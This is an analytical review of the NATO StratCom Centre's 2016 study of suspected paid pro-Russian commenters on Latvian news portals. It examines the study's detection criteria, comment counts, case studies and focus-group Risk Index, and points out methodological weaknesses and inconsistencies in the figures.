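# The NATO StratCom Centre's 2016 study of internet trolling in Latvia

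## What was the study, and why was it done in Latvia?

In January 2016 the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (the Centre), an international research and training centre in Riga, published *Internet Trolling as a Tool of Hybrid Warfare*, a study of reader comments under online news articles in Latvia. The researchers wanted to know whether Russia was paying people to post there, how much those people wrote, and whether they changed anyone's opinion. They found 48 internet addresses whose comments looked like paid work, though they could not confirm that anyone had paid for them. Those addresses accounted for about 1.5% of all comments in the week under study, and the researchers saw little sign that the comments influenced other readers.

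NATO StratCom COE acknowledges on its web page for the report that the findings gave no proof of the extensive trolling "that had been assumed when undertaking the study".

### The Centre and the research team

Latvia proposed the Centre a year before Russia annexed Crimea. In a letter of 20 February 2013, Latvia's chief of defence offered to create it, according to the treaty text on Likumi.lv, a Latvian database of legislation. The Centre says it began work in January 2014. On 1 July of that year, seven states (Estonia, Germany, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and the United Kingdom) signed the memorandums that established it, and NATO accredited it on 1 September.

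Despite its name, the Centre is outside NATO's command structure, answers to no other NATO body and does not speak for the alliance. Its member countries staff and fund it, and each has one vote on the steering committee, which has a Latvian chairman and approves the programme of work. Nine more countries have joined since 2014, including Finland, Sweden, Canada, the United States and Spain, and NATO StratCom COE's *About us* page lists France, Australia, Greece and Norway as in the process of joining. The study is therefore research funded by a group of governments, not a statement of NATO policy. Those governments had an interest in the subject, so a result that fell short of their expectations is somewhat more credible.

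The Centre commissioned the study from the Latvian Institute of International Affairs, which carried it out with Riga Stradiņš University. The team had seven members: Andris Sprūds, Anda Rožukalne, Klāvs Sedlenieks, Mārtiņš Daugulis, Diāna Potjomkina, Beatrix Tölgyesi and Ilvija Bruģe. Communication specialists worked out how to identify trolls, and political scientists assessed the effect on public opinion, partly through focus groups. Rožukalne and Sedlenieks later turned the analysis of the comments into a journal article, *The elusive cyber beasts* (2017), which clarifies several details of the original study.

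The comments date from 29 July to 5 August 2014. The Centre presented preliminary results on 16 July 2015 (its notice omits the year, but 2015 had the only July between the comments and the report). The full report followed in January 2016. By 28 January, StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking website, was offering it for download as *Internet Trolling as a hybrid warfare tool*, the title the Centre had used for the preliminary results.

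### The summer of 2014

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and a war between Ukrainian forces and pro-Russian separatists followed in eastern Ukraine. On 17 July a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over the area. On 29 July the European Union broadened its narrowly targeted sanctions to cover Russian finance and manufacturing, and Russia responded with its own within two weeks.

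The researchers chose the week that began on 29 July because they thought trolling might peak then. If they were right, the shares they measured are higher than in an ordinary week that year.

By then journalists had been writing about paid pro-Kremlin commenters for at least two years, and NATO StratCom COE reviews their reporting at some length. In February 2012 the Guardian reported that, according to hacked emails, a pro-Kremlin group ran a network of internet trolls. In June 2014 Max Seddon of BuzzFeed News reported that one such operation set daily quotas of 50 comments on news articles, posts from six Facebook accounts, and 50 tweets across ten Twitter accounts.

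Reporters from the Finnish outlet Yle Kioski then investigated the Internet Research Agency, the company allegedly behind a "troll factory" in St Petersburg. They found that it had advertised ten jobs for day and night shifts, with titles such as "social-media specialist". When they photographed its building, security guards stopped them and said it belonged to the government. In April 2015 Shaun Walker of the Guardian published interviews with two former employees of an alleged troll headquarters, where hundreds of bloggers reportedly worked around the clock.

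The researchers also searched Russia's published strategy papers, including the military doctrine of December 2014, and found no mention of trolling. They did not expect any, since a covert method loses much of its value once a state admits to it. That is a fair point, but it means the papers are not evidence for or against state direction of trolling. The evidence for state direction comes from leaks, former employees and reporters' investigations.

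Latvian officials and broadcasters believed that the same thing was happening in Latvia. The Lithuania Tribune's *Latvia overrun by Kremlin-financed internet trolls* relays a report by the Latvian Security Police, who said they had uncovered both trolling and the republication of Russian propaganda there. On 14 July 2015, two days before the Centre presented its preliminary results, the news portal Apollo repeated a television report that several armies of trolls were active in the country. The researchers cite that item as an example of the widely held opinion they set out to test, and remark that such news stories seldom rest on careful, transparent research.

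### Classic trolls and hybrid trolls

Hybrid warfare usually means combining regular military force with intelligence work, subversion, cyber attacks and information campaigns. Analysts often used the term for Russia's conduct in Ukraine. The researchers call the concept neither new nor helpful, and quote the security scholar Damien Van Puyvelde's objection that any threat can count as hybrid if it takes more than one form. They consider "information warfare" more precise, but kept "hybrid" in their title and in their name for the kind of commenter they were looking for.

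The researchers use "classic troll" for someone who posts only to shock, enrage or frighten other users. Classic trolls may write about politics, but only to provoke. A hybrid troll also provokes people, but is a hired pro-Russian commenter who promotes a particular ideology under the direction of a state or state institution. Svetoka makes the same distinction in *Interneta troļļi Latvijas ziņu portālos*, a set of slides from the Centre, which describes the classic troll as a natural inhabitant of the internet without an ideology and the hybrid troll as an instrument of propaganda with political or military aims. In most of the study, "troll" means a hybrid troll.

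This definition depends on who employs the commenter, which readers cannot see. They can see only the language, links, opinions and repetition in the comments. The researchers accept that hybrid trolls appear to behave like classic ones and differ only in their intentions, although they expect hybrid trolls to post more disinformation and conspiracy theories. They also allow that a resident of Latvia who sincerely supports Russia might post exactly the same things without being paid. They list the possibility that Latvia had no paid trolls at all, and that the stories about them were themselves disinformation.

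In August 2015, in The Baltic Times' *Ambassador to NATO*, Latvia's new ambassador to the alliance described a recent group of commenters who wrote more professionally than the "angry adolescents" he took many trolls to be. He thought they fitted the description of troll-factory staff, but here too it was hard to prove that they were.

The 48 addresses can therefore be described only as suspected trolls. The Guardian's *Europe's new cold war turns digital as Vladimir Putin expands media offensive* (2016) covered the Centre's presentation of the study to an audience that included diplomats and military officers. It reported that 1.45% of the comments were from hybrid trolls, without mentioning that the researchers had been unable to confirm this.

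### Latvia's two audiences

In the foreword, the Centre says it chose Latvia because of the strong division between Latvian-language and Russian-language information, the country's history, and its potential vulnerability to Russian tactics. Convenience probably played a part too, since the Centre and both research institutions are in Riga.

According to NATO StratCom COE, 37.2% of Latvia's residents spoke Russian as their first language. Few outlets served Latvian and Russian speakers equally well. Latvian public television had never prioritised programmes for Russian speakers, the local Russian-language press had shrunk, and channels from Russia filled the gap. Several dozen of them reached Latvian homes by cable, satellite or internet.

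The most important Russian-language channel for news was PBK, the First Baltic Channel, which carried the output of Russia's First Channel and a local bulletin made in Riga. Russian speakers made up 95% of its news audience, and the largest age group was 50 to 59. The main bulletin from Russia and the local one had almost the same viewers. In the spring of 2014 the Russian bulletin often consisted entirely of reports on Ukraine that favoured Moscow's position, while the local bulletin did not mention the events there, so people who relied on PBK had no other account to compare.

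Opinion on Russia's actions in Ukraine differed along similar lines. In a March 2014 survey, 21% of residents fully or partly supported them, compared with 41% of Russian speakers. According to a study on the website of the Saeima, Latvia's parliament, support for Russian narratives is also higher among people who regularly use Russian media. Neither result shows how much of the difference is due to television and how much to viewers choosing channels they already agree with. The researchers regret not having precise data on what else viewers of the Russian channels watched and read.

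The division was also incomplete. Russian-language television had a following among ethnic Latvians. In a survey of minority residents in mid-2014, 25% of respondents used the Russian version of the Delfi news portal to follow events in Latvia, and 24% used the Latvian version. Almost half used no news portal for this purpose, so trolls in the comment sections could not reach them.

Rožukalne analysed the portals' coverage of Russia and Ukraine for the week of 17 to 24 September 2014 and found that they all took stories from the same few suppliers. These included the Russian news agencies ITAR-TASS and RIA Novosti, the Russian websites lenta.ru and gazeta.ru, and one Ukrainian source, unian.ua. Only a small part of the daily output was about Ukraine. For example, delfi.lv ran two to four such stories a day out of 42 to 56, and rus.tvnet.lv ran at least seven out of 90 to 100. Quotations from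 Russian leaders, taken from RIA Novosti, dominated in the Russian-language versions.

The researchers argue from this that extensive paid trolling in the comments was not necessary in Latvia. Readers already got Russia's version of events from articles published under the name of an independent Latvian portal, and part of the public already agreed with it.

The argument is plausible, but it makes Latvia an odd choice for the study. The Centre picked Latvia because Russian media were strong there, which is also a reason to expect few trolls. A low count in Latvia is therefore weak evidence about countries where Moscow has no such channels. The argument is also weaker for Latvian-speaking readers than for Russian-speaking ones, because Russian television reached them less and paid commenters would have had more reason to try to influence them. Finally, the argument concerns what would have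 been sensible for Russia to do, which may not be what it did, since governments sometimes pay for things they do not need.

### Comment sections, not social networks

All the comments came from the news portals delfi.lv, tvnet.lv and apollo.lv, in their Latvian and Russian versions. Rožukalne and Sedlenieks give a more exact list of five sites, with Delfi and Tvnet in both languages and Apollo, which Tvnet had bought in March 2014, in Latvian only. None of the material came from social networks such as Facebook or Twitter.

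The foreword is mostly about social media and the Centre's assigned task of studying how they can serve as a weapon. That task was wider than this one study, so the foreword can give a misleading impression of it. In a summary report, NATO StratCom COE lists the Latvian work beside two other pieces of research, one on social media in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine and one on the networks of the terrorist group Daesh (Islamic State).

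Rožukalne and Sedlenieks defend the choice of news sites by pointing to the size of their audience. Delfi reached 66% of Latvia's internet users, while only 17.5% visited Facebook every day and 5.4% Twitter. The comparison is a little uneven because it sets Delfi's total reach against daily use of the social networks, and the social network figures come from 2012. It also doesn't explain why the study left out draugiem.lv, a Latvian social network that 60% of internet users visited. Still, the comment sections of the big portals were a reasonable place to look for public political argument in 2014.

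News comments would be a poorer choice of data now. Latvia has since banned Russia's television channels and online news sources, and Hirss (2025), in *Echoes from Kremlin*, finds the Kremlin's narratives circulating on Russian-language social media accounts that anyone in the country can still access. Studying only news comments was a limitation even for 2014. Of the quotas that Seddon reported, only the 50 daily comments on news articles were the kind of activity the researchers could have detected, because their data did not include Facebook or Twitter accounts.

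The portals' administrators gave the researchers every comment users submitted that week, including those that moderators or filters later removed. This unusually full coverage of the comment sections let the researchers count what suspected trolls tried to publish, which was much more than readers saw.

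## How did the researchers look for paid trolls, and what did they find?

For each of the 207,707 comments, the researchers had the date, the article's title, the text, the commenter's nickname and an IP identifier. The portals had replaced the real IP addresses with these identifiers to protect commenters' privacy. The researchers could therefore group comments from the same address, but could not see who used it or what country it was in.

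NATO StratCom COE accepts that the nickname and identifier alone cannot reliably identify individual authors. Everyone in an office may share one address, a single person may post from home, work and a phone, and anyone can change nicknames at will.

### From assumptions to criteria

The researchers had no confirmed paid troll from Latvia to use as a model, so they reasoned about how one would behave. They assumed that an employer would pay by the amount of work, so a troll would post a lot. Staging an argument between two false characters might persuade readers, but it would be difficult and costly, so a troll would keep to one side. The fastest way to produce many comments would be to paste material from pro-Kremlin media. A troll would avoid conversation because it takes time, and because changing an opponent's mind takes a sophistication that the researchers did not expect from "an average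 student being paid to generate many messages". A troll would also have no reason to discuss everyday subjects such as car radiators or mushrooms.

From these assumptions they derived six criteria. A suspected troll had to:

1. post more than 15 comments during the week;
2. be consistently pro-Russian;
3. post links to pro-Russian websites, or large pieces of text copied from them;
4. generally stay out of conversations with other users;
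5. keep off mundane and non-political topics, unless the comment itself was political and pro-Russian;
6. repeat the same messages instead of writing new ones to suit the discussion.

A further rule excluded anti-Russian commenters with the same habits from most of the study.

The second criterion is the hardest to apply, because the study never defines "pro-Russian". NATO StratCom COE refers readers to the methods section for an explanation, but that section doesn't contain one. It is unclear, for example, whether someone who opposed the sanctions because they hurt Latvian exporters would count as pro-Russian.

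The researchers sorted the comments by IP identifier, read them by hand, and marked the addresses that seemed to meet the criteria. They then rechecked the marked addresses and removed those that did not fit. One address, number 219, posted anti-Russian comments on the Latvian-language sites and pro-Russian comments on the Russian-language ones. The researchers called the case unclear and kept only the Russian-language comments. By their own second criterion they should have dropped the address, since two people sharing a connection could easily produce this pattern.

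Evidence from inside the Russian operation contradicts some of the researchers' assumptions. *One Professional Russian Troll Tells All* (Volchek and Sindelar, 2015) is an interview with Marat Burkhard, a blogger who had spent two months at the St Petersburg "troll factory". Burkhard worked in a team of three that staged debates. One member played a "villain" who criticised the authorities, and the other two answered, one with a picture and one with a link. The villain would have failed the Latvian study's consistency test, and all three would have had trouble meeting its rule against conversation. Burkhard's team wrote in Russian on the forums of Russian towns, so its methods may not have been used in Latvia, where commenters on half the sites needed Latvian. The researchers cite the interview in their review of press reports but do not discuss what it means for their criteria.

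### Comment counts

The researchers found 48 suspected trolls among 20,006 IP identifiers, or about 0.2%. These suspected trolls had posted 2,967 comments. The researchers calculated the suspected trolls' share of all comments, but these included comments on sport and cooking, so they also calculated the share in trolled articles, those with at least one comment from a suspected troll.

| | Suspected trolls' comments | Other comments | Published share | Share of all comments |
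|---|---|---|---|---|
| All articles | 2,967 | 204,740 | 1.45% | 1.43% |
| Trolled articles, both languages | 2,967 | 79,808 | 3.72% | 3.58% |
| Trolled articles, Russian-language sites | 1,243 | 31,149 | 3.99% | 3.84% |
| Trolled articles, Latvian-language sites | 1,721 | 48,499 | 3.55% | 3.43% |

The published percentages are slightly too high because they divide the suspected trolls' comments by everyone else's comments instead of by the total. The last column corrects this, and the overall pattern is the same. The study also gives the Russian-language count as 1,242 in some places and 1,243 in others, and an import error left a few comments without a recorded language.

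Trolled articles drew 82,775 comments, about 40% of the week's total, so suspected trolls were present in many of the busiest discussions but wrote a small part of them. They wrote a larger share under some articles, including 23 of the 29 comments under a rus.tvnet.lv article about how sanctions might overshadow a railway celebration.

That example conflicts with the study's later chapter on the focus groups, where NATO StratCom COE describes hybrid trolls as much rarer on the Russian-language sites, with at most one such message per article. The counts, however, show a slightly higher share there than on the Latvian-language sites. That chapter deals mainly with articles about sanctions and NATO, so it may describe a different selection, but the railway article was about sanctions too. The counts are the better evidence because the researchers took them from the complete set of comments.

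Suspected trolls averaged about 62 comments each in the week, compared with about 10 per identifier overall. Much of this difference arises because the first criterion excluded addresses with 15 comments or fewer. A comparison with other addresses that passed the same threshold would be more useful, but the study gives no figure for those.

Sixty-two is also low for a full-time job. Burkhard's quota was 135 comments per 12-hour shift. In DFRLab's *The Russians Who Exposed Russia’s Trolls*, a woman who answered an advertisement for an "internet operator" in 2013 describes a target of around 100 a day, and Seddon's report for BuzzFeed gave 50 a day on news articles. At those rates, between six and twelve full-time workers could have written all 2,967 comments. Either the suspects were not working to such quotas, or they posted mostly on other sites or from other addresses. The threshold of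 15 comments a week, about two a day, was low enough to include many keen amateurs.

### What the suspected trolls wrote about

The researchers sorted the articles into 13 topics and counted the suspected trolls' comments under each. Events in Ukraine received 29% of the comments, Russia's embargo on Western goods 14%, Western sanctions 13%, and Latvian news connected with Russian aggression 10%. The shooting down of flight MH17, international news related to Ukraine, and Russian news related to Ukraine received 8% each. Altogether, 90% of the comments were on articles connected with the conflict.

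NATO StratCom COE treats this concentration as further evidence of hybrid trolling. The evidence is weak because the selection criteria helped produce the concentration. The researchers had excluded people who chatted about everyday matters and selected consistently pro-Russian commenters, in a week when Russia was in the news mainly because of Ukraine. They also give no breakdown of what other commenters wrote about. The MH17 crash and the new sanctions were recent, so ordinary readers were probably commenting heavily on the same articles.

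Paid commenters do follow the news closely. Lyudmila Savchuk, who infiltrated the St Petersburg operation, told the American broadcaster VOA that after the opposition politician Boris Nemtsov was murdered in February 2015, managers ran between units moving staff from blogs to the comment sections of news websites. Such an operation would produce a burst of comments on one subject, but unpaid commenters also produce one after a shocking event.

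About 2% of the suspected trolls' comments were on mundane topics such as car repairs and what to wear in warm weather. The researchers suggest that some trolls were bored, or that some of these commenters were not hired trolls. The second explanation is at least as likely as the first.

### The copy-paste test

Sorting by address can miss a troll who keeps changing address, because the troll's comments will seem to come from many people who each post very little. The researchers therefore tested a second hypothesis, that paid trolls were flooding the comment sections with identical messages from different addresses.

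They found 9,784 messages that appeared more than once. Most were each repeated from a single address, so the first search had already covered them. Only 924 messages, or 0.4% of all comments, came from more than one address. Of these, 40% were anti-Russian, 14% were pro-Russian, and 11% concerned Latvian politics. The remaining 35% were on other topics and were mostly commercial spam, usually sexual, according to Rožukalne and Sedlenieks. When the researchers checked the addresses behind the copied messages against their criteria, they found no one else they were convinced was a troll.

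NATO StratCom COE kept the failed hypothesis in its conclusions, listing "repeated messages posted from different IP addresses and/or nicknames" among the signs of a hybrid troll. Its guide for ordinary readers also advises searching for the same message under different profiles. Anyone who followed that advice in the study's own data would have found nearly three times as many anti-Russian messages as pro-Russian ones. The conclusions also mention poor language skills, possibly the result of machine translation, although this was not one of the criteria and the study gives no count of it.

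The failed test also does not rule out trolls who used many addresses. It could detect only identical messages, so a troll could have escaped it by changing a few words. The follow-up check required more than 15 comments from each address, so it would have missed a troll who posted only a few from each.

*Exposing Paid Opinion Manipulation Trolls* (Mihaylov, Koychev and colleagues, 2021) quotes a leaked Bulgarian document that offered 250 comments a month by "virtual users" from "different (non-recurring) IP addresses". The alleged client was Bulgaria's ruling Socialist party, not Russia. If anyone bought a similar service in Latvia, sorting by IP address would probably have missed it.

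### Four case studies

To see how suspected trolls behaved, the researchers selected the seven most active, those with more than 100 comments under more than 20 articles in the week, and described four typical ones.

| Nickname | IP identifiers | Comments | Articles | Habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novorossiya ("New Russia") | 5 | 156 | 49 | Pasted extracts from Russian media on both language versions of Delfi; disputed news from Ukraine |
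| jurmala, and many other names | 1 | 323 | 66 | Repeated angry slogans in Latvian on Apollo; did not interact with others |
| Vaira the watch-thief, and a few other names | 2 | 119 | 25 | Posted links to propaganda videos on Apollo; criticised supporters of Ukraine by nickname |
| Lieutenant-colonel Gotzmann | 1 | 116 | 15 | Defended Russia's account of MH17 on rus.delfi.lv; polite, and argued with others |

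These four wrote 714 comments, about a quarter of all comments by suspected trolls. That total therefore depends heavily on whether the researchers judged a few prolific commenters correctly.

The user Novorossiya most closely matched the researchers' idea of a paid troll. One of this user's comments, copied from a Russian website, claimed that the wreckage of MH17 was actually MH370's, the Malaysian airliner that had disappeared in March 2014. Novorossiya posted 21 of the 97 comments under a single article about Ukraine's prime minister.

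This case also shows why 48 identifiers do not mean 48 people. The name appeared at five addresses, which posted 51, 48, 26, 21 and 10 comments. The researchers treated all five as one troll because of the shared nickname. If they were right, the number of people behind the 48 identifiers may be smaller than 48. But "Novorossiya" was also a political slogan in 2014, and several supporters of the separatists could have chosen it independently. The address with 10 comments does not meet the threshold of more than 15, and the study does not explain whether it is among the 48. (The article counts for the five addresses add up to 48, although the published total is 49.)

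The jurmala case has the opposite problem, because one address used many nicknames. Some of the nicknames were addressed to a target, such as the US embassy or Latvia's foreign minister. The comments called a Latvian politician a criminal who took orders from Washington, argued that Russia could sell Latvia cheaper energy, and included antisemitic remarks. The case study mentions no links to Russian websites and no text copied from them, which the third criterion requires. An employer might have paid for these comments, but they also read like the work of an angry local resident with a lot of free time.

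The researchers sometimes used political sympathies as a clue. They say the nickname "Vaira the watch-thief", which refers to a scandal involving a former Latvian president, immediately shows the commenter's loyalties. It may, but an unpaid supporter would have such loyalties too.

Gotzmann fits the criteria least well. The sixth criterion describes someone who repeats a message regardless of context, but this commenter was courteous, gave reasons for criticising experts' conclusions, and responded to the details of each article. NATO StratCom COE is also inconsistent about the fourth criterion, saying that Gotzmann "actively participates in discussions by arguing with other users" but also that the commenter did not join the conversations that followed. In their later article, Rožukalne and Sedlenieks mention only rhetorical questions. Gotzmann commented on only 15 articles, too few to meet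 the rule for inclusion in the case studies.

### Paid or sincere?

A sincere supporter of Russia could meet all six criteria. To find out how often they would mistake such people for hired trolls, the researchers would have needed some commenters they knew were paid and others they knew were unpaid.

Mihaylov and colleagues knew of 15 paid trolls on the forum of the newspaper Dnevnik, where users must sign in to comment, because the Bulgarian outlet Bivol had published leaked documents exposing them. The team trained a computer program to distinguish users whom several others had called trolls from users whom nobody had called a troll. They then tested it on four of the paid trolls and four ordinary users. It correctly classified three of the paid trolls and all four ordinary users, but the team warned against drawing firm conclusions from eight people.

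Their results give the Latvian criteria some support. The paid trolls wrote about twice as many comments per active day as ordinary users, and tended to stay out of personal "battles". But nine of the 15 had posted fewer than 40 comments in data covering more than two years, so few of those nine are likely to have passed a threshold of more than 15 in a week. The paid trolls also posted mostly on working days and during office hours. Posting time is a useful sign because it does not depend on anyone's opinions, but none of the Latvian criteria covers it. Bulgarian party workers may also behave differently from commenters hired by Russia.

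The researchers could also have checked their method against anti-Russian commenters. They noticed many at a glance, but left them out because they lacked the time and resources to analyse them. If dozens of anti-Russian addresses had also posted heavily, pasted links and ignored replies, those habits would have looked more like ordinary online partisanship than signs of Russian employment. The copy-paste test suggests the same, because the researchers thought that most of the anti-Russian messages repeated across addresses probably did not come from paid trolls. They therefore accepted that unpaid people also post repeated messages.

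Deciding whether someone is "consistently pro-Russian" or "generally" avoids conversation takes judgement, so a second person usually classifies the same material independently and the results are compared. The study reports no such comparison. A longer period would also have helped, because a week is too short to show whether a commenter kept up a steady output for months or changed subject when new instructions might have arrived.

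The researchers acknowledged that identifying trolls involved "a great deal of subjectivity", and that their list may include ordinary commenters and omit real trolls. They also named the short study period and the neglect of anti-Russian commenters as limitations. The 1.45% is the share of comments from addresses that one team judged to fit its description of a paid troll. Since the errors could go in either direction, paid trolling in Latvia could be more or less common than that.

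The researchers give two different answers to the study's main question. At the end of the quantitative analysis, they write that it is "difficult to give an unambiguously positive answer" on whether identifiable paid trolls existed. Forty pages later, after repeating the same counts and topics, they call the evidence "sufficient to prove that pro-Russian trolling is present". They had found no new evidence of payment in between, so their data support the first answer.

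## Did the comments reach readers and change their minds?

Most visitors to the portals probably saw few of the suspected trolls' comments. The portals deleted many of them and hid others that had low ratings, and most internet users did not read comments at all. To see how people reacted to such messages, the researchers showed samples to focus groups, most of which dismissed them. However, the published scores often contradict the descriptions of what the groups said, and the design could not separate the effect of the messages from opinions people already held.

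### How many people saw the comments

The portals deleted 60–70% of the comments by the trolls in the case studies. Software removed some immediately because they contained certain keywords or the user had sent several comments within seconds. Moderators deleted others by hand and banned aggressive users. Deleting by hand could take from a couple of minutes to several days, so people read some comments before they were deleted.

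In its recommendations, NATO StratCom COE states that editors deleted 60–70% of all trolling comments. That figure comes from a few of the most prolific commenters, whose repetition and abuse the portals were trying to stop, so the overall share was probably lower. If editors did delete 60–70% of all 2,967 trolling comments, about 900 to 1,200 remained. These would have been roughly 0.5% of visible comments if the portals had deleted nothing else, and somewhat more in practice, because moderators also removed other people's comments. The study gives no deletion rate for ordinary commenters, so a better estimate is not possible. In any case, readers saw fewer trolling comments than the published 1.45% suggests.

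Readers hid some of the remaining comments by voting them down. Apollo showed the words "Hidden comment" in place of any comment with more minus votes than plus votes, though anyone could click to open it. Readers hid most of the suspected trolls' comments on the Latvian-language portals this way.

The audience for comments was also limited. Rožukalne and Sedlenieks cite a national survey from November 2013 in which 16–20% of internet users regularly read other people's comments, 3–4% wrote comments every day, and 16% wrote them about once a week. These figures are best treated as rough, since they would mean that almost as many people wrote comments as read them. The average visit to a portal lasted 6 to 13 minutes, which left little time for long comment threads, though people typically came back two to four times.

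The exceptions were mainly on the Russian-language portals, where suspected trolls' comments received about as many positive as negative votes, so fewer of them would have been hidden. Readers of the comments under the rus.tvnet.lv railway article would have seen mostly suspect ones, 23 out of 29. The researchers think the even ratings show that more users of these portals already agreed with the comments, which doesn't mean the comments persuaded them. Some users of rus.delfi.lv doubted that the votes were genuine, and they often attacked the suspected trolls or complained that moderators had left radical comments online.

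The researchers suggest that some of Lieutenant-colonel Gotzmann's comments survived moderation because they were polite and rational. Removing abusive comments leaves the ones most likely to persuade someone, although in this case readers' negative votes hid many of them.

### Influence in the comment sections

The researchers could observe influence only through what other commenters wrote in reply, so they could not see how the messages affected most readers, who never comment. NATO StratCom COE nevertheless states that the messages had not changed other users' opinions. Two pages later it says, correctly, that the research was too limited in scope to determine any such changes.

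The researchers' argument for weak influence therefore rests largely on theory. According to cultivation theory, a theory of media effects, people's beliefs change through regular, long-term exposure to sources they consider credible. A few anonymous comments, many of them deleted or disputed, do not fit that description. This argument gives good reason to expect little influence but does not measure it.

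The researchers also argue that people active in comment sections are the least susceptible, because they use many sources and have learned to be critical. Their own focus groups suggest otherwise, since the Homebodies, who spent the most time commenting, were one of the two groups they considered most at risk.

### Five styles of message

The researchers sorted troll comments into five styles for the focus groups. The messages came mainly from articles about European Union sanctions against Russia.

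- **Blame the US** messages are long and look like logical arguments, but always end by blaming the United States. The example asks why Russia would shoot down a Malaysian airliner, and argues that the United States would benefit from dividing Europe and Russia.
- **Bikini** messages are short and naive. The researchers named them after a profile picture of a young woman in a bikini. The example complains that experts are trying to convince people that "only Russia is guilty".
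- **Aggressive** messages are openly hostile. The example says that everything Russia proves is true and everything from the American side is a lie.
- **Wikipedia** messages present accurate information in a misleading context. The example is a chronology of American military operations, which a troll might post under an article criticising Russia's actions in Ukraine.
- **Attachment** messages contain few words and a link, often to a video or a Russian news site. The example says "Everything like it was for us in 1991" and tells readers to follow the link.

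The study does not report how common each style was. Its annex contains one example of each, and if the groups scored only these, any difference between styles may just reflect differences between those five comments.

### The focus groups

The researchers recruited 72 people who used the Latvian-language portals and 40 who used the Russian-language ones. They divided most of the participants into eight lifestyle groups, using a consumer typology they attribute to the American pollster Elmo Roper. Each lifestyle group had eight Latvian-language users and four Russian-language users. The other eight people in each language formed a mixed group, which the researchers called a control group and interviewed again three months later.

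They justify the smaller Russian-speaking groups by the supposed rarity of hybrid trolls on the Russian-language portals, which their own comment counts contradict.

Each session lasted about three hours. The moderator began by asking participants what they thought of the sanctions, Russia's actions in Ukraine and Latvia's response. Participants then read news articles and a real comment section that included suspected troll messages, and tried to pick out the provocative comments. The moderator repeated the opening questions and showed the sample messages one at a time. For each message, participants described its author and said whether it was true and whether they would reply to it or share it. The moderator then asked the opening questions a third time.

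Asking the same questions before and after was a sensible way to look for changes of opinion, but the researchers do not publish the two sets of answers side by side. They describe each group's reactions and give one score per message. The order of the tasks may also have made people more sceptical than they would be at home, because they had hunted for provocative comments before they judged the individual messages.

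### The Risk Index

The researchers scored each group's reaction to each style on a scale from 0 to 8, which they called the Risk Index.

| Score | Does the reader believe the message? | What else happens? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yes | It changes the reader's view of the world and causes fear, anger or another strong emotion |
| 7 | Yes | It changes the reader's view of the world, without the strong emotion |
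| 6 | Yes | The reader cannot accept the view expressed and is upset |
| 5 | Yes | The reader cannot accept the view expressed but is not upset |
| 4 | No, the author is ignorant | The reader is upset that such views exist |
| 3 | No, the author is ignorant | The reader is not upset, but may try to correct the author |
| 2 | No, the author is a troll or other fake | The reader may reply |
| 1 | No, the author is a troll or other fake | The reader ignores or exposes the author |
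| 0 | Never reads comments | No group received this score |

The scale combines belief, emotion and suspicion of the commenter, which do not always go together. For example, a reader who calmly rejects a message but thinks an ordinary person wrote it scores 3, while a reader who calls the commenter a troll scores 1. The first reader may have been right, since nobody had confirmed that the commenters were paid.

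The top two scores also require a change in the reader's view of the world, and no lower score covers someone who believes a message and accepts its view. The scale therefore has no score for people whose existing opinions were confirmed, such as a reader who already blamed the United States and agreed with the message.

### Results by lifestyle group

| Group | Typical members | Blame the US | Bikini | Aggressive | Wikipedia | Attachment | Total |
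|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | Over 50, often retired, least educated | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| Homebodies | Working-class parents aged 26–55 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 30 |
| Organics | Couples aged 36–70 with older children | 8 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 30 |
| Open-minded | Unmarried professionals under 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Demanding | Executives and professionals, some retired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
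| Adventurers | Students and office workers under 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Rational Realists | Well-educated, high-income couples | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Dreamers | Students and workers living with a partner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| All groups | | 29 | 27 | 29 | 23 | 19 | 127 |

The Settled group scored the maximum for every style. Its members thought the aggressive message expressed the opinion of many Russians, and only after a long discussion accepted that someone might have written it to create conflict. They opened the link in the Attachment message and watched the whole video because "this is news".

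Even so, a score of 8 is hard to justify. The Blame the US message split the Settled group three ways. Some wanted Latvia to stay neutral, some wanted stronger sanctions against Russia, and some were certain that the United States was provoking Russia. One number cannot represent all three reactions. By definition, an 8 also means that the message changed the reader's outlook, but NATO StratCom COE says that the Settled "do not actually change their minds" and that the messages reinforced suspicions they already had.

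The researchers warn that Latvians aged 55 to 74 were highly susceptible because 42% of them used the internet. This treats everyone of that age as part of the Settled group, but the Demanding group, which was among the most resistant, also included people of retirement age. The figure also means that most people in the age group were not online to see any comments.

The researchers found Russian speakers about as resistant to the messages as Latvian speakers, and less emotional about them. The Russian-speaking Settled and Homebodies groups believed strongly in Russia's version of events, probably because they watched Russian television. Participants in other groups tended to think all media lied for their own political establishment. The study has no separate table of scores for the Russian-speaking groups, so readers cannot check the comparison with Latvian speakers.

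### Where the scores and the text disagree

NATO StratCom COE calls the Wikipedia and Attachment messages the most effective, though their totals, 23 and 19, are the lowest in the table. It reasons that these unemotional messages caught the attention of people who ignored the rest. Some Open-minded participants wanted to correct the Wikipedia message, and the Dreamers did not notice that its facts were out of context. The case for the Attachment message is weaker. The Demanding group opened the link but lost interest when they saw propaganda, and the Adventurers gave up after a few seconds. Four other groups refused to open links, mostly because they feared viruses.

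The Organics' results are a bigger problem. Their scores are identical to the Homebodies' and well above 20, the researchers' threshold for increased risk, yet the conclusions list them among the groups "highly resistant" to trolling. According to the annex, they were totally indifferent to the Bikini message (scored 7) and did not accept the Blame the US message (scored 8) as reliable. The aggressive message did frighten them, because they believed that real people held such views, but that reaction is closer to a 4.

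The scores in the same row fit the Homebodies well. They found the Blame the US message convincing, were keen to talk to the Bikini commenter, and answered aggression with aggression. Someone may have copied their scores into the Organics' row by mistake, which would explain the contradiction. But the study contains no correction, and the researchers may instead have given the Organics high scores for their emotional reactions.

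Other scores are doubtful too. The Open-minded group has a B, equal to 5, for the Wikipedia message in the annex but a 1 in the table. The Adventurers have a 1 for Blame the US although, according to the annex, they readily believe conspiracy theories. If the Organics were left out and the Open-minded group's score were changed to 5, the Wikipedia message would come first with 22 points, one ahead of Blame the US and Aggressive. The Attachment message would still be last, but the table is too unreliable to show which style was most effective.

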